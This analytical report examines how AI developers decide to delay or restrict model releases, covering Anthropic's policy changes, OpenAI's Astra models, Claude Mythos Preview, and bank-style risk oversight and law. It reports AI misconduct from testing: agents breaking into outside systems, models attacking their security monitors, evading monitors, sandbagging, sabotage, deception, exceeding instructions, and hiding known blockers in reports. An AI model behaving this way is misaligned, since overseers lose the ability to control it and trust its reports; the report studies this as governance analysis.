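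Testing more often can leave less time to improve the tests. Anthropic once required a full round of evaluations every three months. It found that staff were spending their time running tests instead of developing better ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It had also finished one round three days late, which it said allowed the team to produce better evaluations.

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can add safeguards without waiting for proof, as Anthropic says it has done. This works well when the safeguard is much less burdensome than a delay, as a filter on dangerous biology questions may be, but less well if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard.

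### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

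In a post about the new policy, Anthropic gave three further reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that it was "currently not possible" to meet RAND's highest standard for protecting a model's weights from the most capable government hackers.

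Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models (roughly, those that could double the pace of AI progress). If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

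The policy contains no such promise for a close race against a less careful rival, the situation in which Bouvard and Lee's model predicts that firms will skip their checks. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its current policy adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Anthropic's leaders would therefore have to decide at the time, when they will be under the most pressure.

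The argument about rivals is plausible but incomplete. In the trading model, a firm that checks leaves the opportunity open slightly longer, so the others have less reason to hurry. A leading AI developer that pauses might likewise give its rivals room to slow down, or it might lose customers to them. Anthropic's published case focuses on the second possibility. Which outcome is more likely depends on how closely rivals watch each other and whether they want to slow down.

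Money may also have mattered. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei had told a podcast, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Amodei said the company's safety work made this harder. It isn't possible to tell from the new text whether safety or revenue was the stronger motive, because a company that cared only about safety and one that wanted to avoid losing revenue could both have made the change for the reasons Anthropic gave.

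In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much, and ask why any other company should keep a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic replies that it always intended to revise the policy, and that it preferred to change the rules openly before reaching the hardest levels rather than define them so loosely that it could easily comply.

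Anthropic was entitled to revise its policy, and announcing the change was better than quietly reinterpreting the old rule. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when keeping it hurts the company. If Anthropic meant the promise to depend on what rivals did, it could have said so in its 2023 policy, and employees, customers and governments would have known how much to rely on it.

The change may also weaken the position of safety staff inside the company. Anthropic says the old policy made safeguards a condition of launching, which pushed staff to build better filters against biological misuse. It now relies partly on a published list of nonbinding safety goals and will grade itself on them. Safety staff can embarrass management by pointing to a missed goal, but the old rule let them argue that a launch had to wait.

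### When a rival releases first

Suppose OpenAI wants to use its right to loosen safeguards after a rival's release. In this example, OpenAI normally requires a filter that stops 99% of dangerous biology requests, and the rival's equally capable model has a filter that stops 60%. OpenAI could argue that anyone its own model refuses will use the rival's instead, so a 90% filter would add little risk while blocking fewer harmless questions.

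The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits how far a developer can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's. If every developer followed it, two of them could not keep undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards could not use the other to justify weakening them further. But a single developer with no such rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

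The comparison is also hard to make, because OpenAI would need to know how well the rival's filter works and whether misusers would switch. The product team has an incentive to believe they would. A risk function could insist on evidence for both points, but it would have to gather that evidence while the rival was already winning customers.

Other developers took rivals into account less directly. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta, in its 2025 framework, considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, a model could become acceptable because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. The test makes sense for a single release, but several developers could each use it to excuse a danger they had created together.

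### What a delay costs in late 2026

Much more money depends on these decisions than a year earlier. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in one quarter, or about 6% every two weeks. If a two-week delay held up all of that growth, later revenue would be about $1 billion a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. In the second quarter, revenue grew much faster, by about 15% every two weeks. These estimates of the loss are probably too high, because existing models keep attracting customers during a delay, but they leave out any customers who sign with a rival instead. A safety team may therefore find it hardest to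 get more time when the business is growing fastest.

Costs add to the pressure on Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing. The company can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing for years.

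Competition is already affecting prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer whose older model is losing value has another reason to release the next one quickly.

Anthropic could afford to wait a few weeks. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge. A short delay would slow its growth and perhaps lose it some customers, but it would not threaten its survival. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, which competes for many of the same customers, delayed its Astra model in August because it feared hackers would use it.

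## Disputed AI releases and how they ended

OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 is one of the best-documented cases of a developer holding back its main new model, although most of the documents come from OpenAI.

### Astra

OpenAI was preparing Astra to succeed GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI's posts about the delay don't give the planned launch date, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long customers waited.

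Nobody is publicly known to have objected to the launch. The warning came from expert assessments and OpenAI's own tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

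OpenAI treated inconclusive evidence about its Astra model as a reason to slow down, whereas managers had treated such evidence as a reason to go ahead the night before the Challenger launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly backed the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quoted him as writing, "We need a little longer to do this safely," and reported that he hoped it would not be too long.

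OpenAI only partly halted development, and continued training and tests that already met the new controls. This may have satisfied the framework, since the company had listed the controls it wanted and had not yet formally rated the model Critical. But OpenAI was interpreting its own rule. The posts don't mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or name the person who made the final decision.

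OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, presented the two-week training pause together with the possible Critical rating. Two weeks later, OpenAI clarified that it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, to secure the computers it trained on after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. The Critical threshold slowed the release but did not cause the pause.

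OpenAI also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to a right to stop work until overruled, although the research team shares that power over its own work.

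On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate test led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

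OpenAI based its case for release on other tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended filters outside the model to catch some of the requests Astra did not refuse. It also modelled tests on the Hugging Face attack, giving each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

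OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Business customers in its Daybreak security programme got access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that the public version could review code for flaws but refused to write sample attacks. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities.

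The release was narrower than the sales staff might have wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also mistakenly stop customers' long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI paid for extra computing to monitor the model whenever it used tools.

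OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness it had found and disclosed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage. The company pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. That is a fair defence, but it means OpenAI was relying more on Astra's good behaviour when bad behaviour had become harder to spot. It is unknown whether anyone inside the company argued for a longer delay on these grounds.

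Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet by early August Anthropic had also admitted to accidentally breaching outside systems during tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, while OpenAI was still preparing its own launch (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026).

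### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected a big improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved the model because it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Such faults matter more when people leave a model to work alone, because a user who returns after six hours has to rely largely on the model's account of what it did, instead of reading every answer and possibly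 catching a false one.

OpenAI did not say which rule it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, what "the bar" was or how far below it the model fell. None of the framework's capability thresholds covers deception. The closest published rule is OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Since Astra, the company has also required some models to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them.

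It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain's team belongs to the research organisation, an arrangement that critics of the July merger expected to weaken safety objections. Either the team's objection prevailed or the research leaders agreed with it from the start. The cancellation shows that a safety team without an independent reporting line can get the outcome it wants, but one case can't show that the merger did no harm.

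Cancelling was also easier than it would have been a month earlier, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days and OpenAI had released two smaller models the week before. The company lost an improvement and the money it had spent on training, but customers still had a new model to buy.

OpenAI kept other models in the 6.1 generation. It published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) and also sold GPT-6.1 Sol. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming the cancellation.

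In its main safety findings for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-6 Astra instead of the cancelled model. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might fix a program, find that it can't run one of the checks, and report the job as finished without mentioning the check. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

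GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. Its resistance to manipulation had fallen, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model would refuse. The company also restricted help with riskier security work, which also blocked some legitimate research, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

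Why OpenAI released this model is only partly known. OpenAI may have trained away the worst of the earlier behaviour. It may also have decided that a model about as well behaved as one already on sale was good enough. That would be a weak standard if OpenAI used it repeatedly, because each new model could be slightly worse in one respect and still look similar to the last. Mowshowitz adds that tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them, so behaviour may worsen while scores stay the same. The missing evidence is the results of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of deception.

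### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had models of similar ability, and it offered up to $100 million in free use.

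No internal dispute over this decision is publicly known. No written rule forced it either, since Anthropic stated in the system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Management could have released the model more widely under its own interpretation of the policy, so the protection depended on what Anthropic's leaders wanted to do.

A narrow release of this kind has a good safety argument, since software companies need time to write fixes and the public needs time to install them. But the developer also chooses which companies receive a powerful tool first. A small firm may have to wait for help even if it has the same vulnerable software as a large one, and outsiders can't easily check whether the developer picked partners for their importance to security or their value as customers.

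Anthropic could also restrict access without giving up the market. It intended to charge partners once they had used their credits. Its main rival, OpenAI, was preparing a security product for selected partners that same week, according to Claw Times, so it was not about to offer equivalent abilities to everyone. In September, Anthropic repeated the arrangement, releasing Fable 5.1 widely and reserving Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had chosen.

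### OpenAI's adult mode

The dispute over "adult mode" was about a feature rather than a dangerous capability. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. OpenAI missed that date and postponed the launch to early 2026.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's advisory council of outside experts on well-being opposed the plan in January. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. The newspaper also reported that some staff shared these worries, and that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given those minors access to the feature.

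The objectors could not rely on OpenAI's framework on catastrophic risk, because it covers a different kind of harm. The advisers had only a right to be consulted.

In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed its vice president in charge of product policy the month before. The executive had expressed opposition to adult mode to colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The executive said the allegation was false, and the company said the departure was unrelated to any issue the executive had raised.

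The timing fits both accounts, and outsiders have not seen the evidence needed to decide between them. Even a justified dismissal could have made colleagues more hesitant, because they would know that a prominent opponent of the plan had been fired but not necessarily why.

The objectors then got much of what they wanted. In March OpenAI postponed the feature again, citing higher priorities, and the *Financial Times* reported later that month that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The reported reasons included staff and investor concerns and a wish for more research on the effects of such conversations. The influence of the advisers' arguments is unknown, because even an executive who never accepted them could have dropped a feature that threatened the company's reputation and took engineers away from more profitable work.

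### Employees who doubt the strongest models

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

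OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models.

The article is good evidence of serious disagreement at both companies. How widespread it is remains unclear, because "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a journalist. Those who spoke may also know only part of the evidence. However, neither company disputed the central worry in its reply.

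Anthropic's reply points to a weakness in judging who won by whether a model was released. If a safety team gets a launch cancelled but engineers keep using the model, the dangers of internal use remain. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users, but the company's public explanation did not make clear what it would do with GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

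### Which explanation fits best

The cases differ in whether a written threshold applied, whether something had recently gone wrong, whether a senior person supported restraint, and how much the developer stood to lose by waiting.

| Case | Written threshold | Recent incident | Senior support for restraint | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical rating for hacking, later confirmed | Hugging Face, weeks earlier | Altman | Probably high, but only for some weeks | Delay, then release with limits |
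| GPT-6.1 Astra | None for deception | Hugging Face, two months earlier | Jain | Moderate, since GPT-6 Astra was on sale | Cancelled |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None that required the restriction | No outside incident known to have prompted it | Anthropic's leadership | Reduced by access for partners | Restricted to chosen organisations |
| Adult mode | None | None known to have decided it | Unclear; Altman had announced the feature | Probably low | Shelved |

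The written threshold best explains how the Astra delay began. It gave OpenAI a reason to act before anyone had proved the danger, and it listed what to do. It doesn't explain the other results. Even for hacking, the threshold determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, not whether it could launch. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both met the Critical threshold and still went on sale. A risk function that relies on thresholds can therefore win better safeguards but still lose the argument against releasing the model.

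Recent incidents explain the training pause, which OpenAI linked directly to the Hugging Face incident. They may also have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that exceeded its instructions would have looked much more alarming two months after agents escaped a test than the year before. But OpenAI has not said that the incidents influenced that decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the July attack, so the attack can't explain that restriction.

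Senior support is the hardest explanation to test. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, so every successful objection to a dangerous model will appear to have had a senior sponsor. That sponsorship is informative only if we know whether the leader already wanted to wait or was persuaded by the risk staff. The adult mode case is slightly more informative because OpenAI shelved the feature even though its best-known backer was the chief executive.

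One explanation that fits all four cases is that the developer could tolerate what it lost by waiting. OpenAI delayed Astra for only weeks and could still sell it. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a closely related model was still new. Anthropic could serve its most important security customers without a public launch. Adult mode was a minor addition to a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. Bouvard and Lee's model would also predict this pattern, since a firm is more willing to check when it can do so without losing the opportunity.

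The Astra delay fits this explanation least well. OpenAI held back its main model while its closest rival was preparing to launch, and it gave up some sales of the ability it most wanted to sell. The threshold and the incident probably led it to accept a higher cost than it otherwise would have. OpenAI may have internal estimates of that cost, but it has not published them. Most plausibly, thresholds and incidents start a delay, and the cost of waiting largely determines how long it lasts. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially as nobody outside the companies can measure the costs properly.

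### The objections nobody hears about

These cases also can't show how often risk functions win such disputes. Companies have an incentive to announce that they delayed a model for safety, because the announcement reassures customers and governments. But they have reason to keep quiet when they overrule their safety staff, who may have signed confidentiality agreements.

Suppose risk staff at several developers seriously oppose 40 launches and get their way in ten. The companies announce four of the ten, and a newspaper reports one of the 30 overruled objections. The public then knows of five disputes, four of which the risk staff won, so they seem to win 80% of the time when the true figure is 25%.

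Overruled objections are most likely to become public when the launch goes badly. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only after withdrawing the update. Those doubts would probably have stayed private if users had not noticed the flattery.

Some of the risk teams' victories also stay private, such as when a product team agrees to an extra week of testing after one conversation. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was reported by *The Wall Street Journal* before OpenAI confirmed it.

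## Auditors, regulators and employees who report outside the company

Developers can keep most overruled objections private because few outsiders have a right to see them. Auditors and regulators may have that right, courts can order a company to hand over documents, and employees can report concerns to the authorities. The possibility of disclosure also affects internal arguments that outsiders never learn about.

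Suppose again that a tester finds, six days before a launch, that a filter has missed an answer useful for making a biological weapon. If the tester advises against releasing the model, the product team can ask how likely an attack is, and the chief executive can weigh the reply against lost sales. But if the law binds the company to a published rule about filters, the tester can argue that the rule forbids the release. The discussion is then more about what the rule means than how likely an attack is, and a chief executive who releases the model anyway risks breaking the law.

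A risk team that says "we may not" is less persuasive if the rule is vague, if nobody outside the company would find out about a violation, or if the penalty is small. A two-week delay might cost $20 million, while California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation, so a company that considered only the money would pay the fine. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American security regimes that try to make protection worthwhile for companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. These regimes need a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties, and they leave more gaps when any of these is weak.

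### Bank supervisors and the chief risk officer

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which replaced guidance from 2010, calls for chief risk officers (CROs) with enough rank, independence and resources to do the job. Under the principles, the CRO should be able to meet the board without executive directors present, and the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's pay and budget. Supervisors should talk regularly with the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit, and should find out how often the board meets them.

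A bank that removes its CRO should discuss the reasons with its supervisor. In the dispute over the bonds, a chief executive who wanted to dismiss the CRO for opposing the trading desk would have to explain the dismissal to an official who might already have heard the CRO's side. The supervisor should also have the power to demand changes in the bank's policies, management or board. But these are guidelines, and each country decides how to apply them.

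The Basel Committee also warns about CROs who sit on the committee that approves loans. A CRO who has approved a loan may find it awkward to criticise the loan later, so some banks let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve releases, could face the same difficulty if a released model turns out worse than expected.

Access to a supervisor doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Its supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

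American regulators have since moved towards lighter supervision. The OCC has proposed exempting all but the largest banks from its risk management guidelines. In October 2025, it and another bank regulator also proposed reserving formal criticism mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances or that broke the law. Supporters expect examiners to spend less time on trivial faults. But supervisors might give less help to a CRO with a poor reporting line if they had to connect that reporting line to a likely loss before criticising it.

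### Britain's named managers

After the financial crisis, British regulators struggled to establish which executives were responsible for their banks' failures, because committees had made many of the decisions. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall".

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, was the response. Banks need a regulator's approval before they appoint people to the most senior jobs, including chief executive, CRO and head of internal audit. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Every year, the bank itself must certify that more junior staff who could do serious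 harm are fit for their jobs.

Under these rules, the head of a trading desk has a personal reason to take a risk manager's email seriously. If the trade breaks a rule, the email is evidence that the desk head knew about the danger. The desk head can reduce the position or write down a good reason for keeping it, and either is better than ignoring the warning. The CRO is also a named manager and takes a personal risk by keeping quiet.

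Most people subject to the regime report that it has changed behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper, around 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation saw a positive effect on individuals. But Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the industry. Firms also have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. Mondaq reported that in a separate survey of 60 senior managers by the trade association UK Finance, banks appeared more cautious about risk, but there was less evidence of change among other staff.

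Independent researchers have found more mixed results. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who avoided risk or called in lawyers to protect themselves. Most saw little effect on recruitment, contrary to a common fear. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, a study of Australia's similar regime based on a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations, concluded that executives who felt more accountable managed risk more diligently.

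This is reasonable evidence that personal accountability makes managers think harder and keep better records, but weak evidence that banks lose less money or do less harm, because it relies mostly on people's descriptions of their own conduct.

Regulators have rarely used their power to punish managers under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Jones, a Reuters journalist, described the case as the first under the regime and still a relatively rare one. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether penalties are rare because managers now behave well or because regulators don't pursue them. Hickman had argued earlier, in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (2022), that inconsistent messages and hesitant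 enforcement were holding the regime back.

Britain is loosening these rules. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets a target of halving the regime's administrative burden. Ministers plan to remove the certification rules from legislation and to let banks fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. In October, regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). They estimated the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people in. The government intends to keep senior managers personally accountable,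 including those whose appointments would no longer need approval.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

An AI developer has no equivalent of a bank supervisor in regular contact with the risk staff, but it can set up an internal audit team, the third line in the three lines model. Auditors would check whether researchers and risk staff do what the company claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work.

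The head of internal audit would report to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The audit team would be separate from the product and safety teams, and its members' pay would not depend on launches. The auditors could work at three levels, shown here with the tester's dispute about the filter.

| Level | What auditors check | In the filter dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities and safeguards work | Repeat the tests the filter failed | Results go out of date quickly, and the work needs scarce specialists |
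| Systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents | Find out whether staff would notice a user getting past the filter | Cannot reveal how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, what they know and whether they follow the rules | Find out whether the test results reached the chief executive | Can look sound while technical controls fail |

The American credit bureau Equifax illustrates the last weakness. It had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 hackers got in through a known flaw that it had failed to fix. Auditors might have found the flaw by checking its systems, but probably not by checking its committees. Similarly, an audit of OpenAI's systems in June 2026 could have revealed that the company was not running its monitor on its hacking tests.

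Auditors are too slow to settle most disputes about a launch. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three models would come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Quarterly audits would keep the findings more current but take safety staff away from their own work. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing governance yearly and auditing more often only where the danger changes fastest.

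Staffing may be the hardest part. Professional auditors know how to gather evidence and write for a board, but few know how to test an AI model. A developer's own researchers do, but one who moves into audit could end up checking a safeguard they helped build. Outside firms are independent and experienced in auditing, but a developer may not want to show them its most sensitive information.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company, supported by outside specialists. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. This protects the company's secrets but leaves the reviewers dependent on its honesty.

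A developer could also outsource internal audit at first and build its own audit team later. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The case for internal audit at AI developers still rests on experience in other industries, because nobody has measured its effect at an AI developer.

### What the law requires of developers

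California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also describe the internal governance that will put the rules into practice, but the developer designs that governance. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make misleading statements about whether it is complying.

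New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It places a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, who can show that they meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The eighth commitment in the code's safety chapter is to make particular people responsible for risk. A board or similar body must oversee the risks, managers must own them, and somebody must provide assurance that the whole process works. An executive who monitors the process must not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. American guidelines require a similar separation at large banks. OpenAI signed the code, so its chief research officer, who oversees the safety teams, could not also hold this monitoring job.

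| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties have been enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
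| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

Only the European fine is comparable to the revenue from a launch. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

SB 53 also covers models before release. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This gives officials some view of internal deployment, which companies can otherwise keep almost entirely private.

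### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its voluntary Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Since January 2026, the company has risked penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the framework. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for hacking capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

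Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. It had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied instead on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

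Critics disputed OpenAI's reading and argued that the company should have settled the meaning before the launch, since a clarification published with the model can easily be written to fit the result. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty has followed, so the legal question remains open.

The law may still have strengthened the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's chief executive can ignore the group's advice, but the company cited its judgement as part of a legal defence. That defence would have been weaker if the chief executive had overruled the group. This reliance also puts pressure on the group, because the company needs its experts to reach a particular conclusion.

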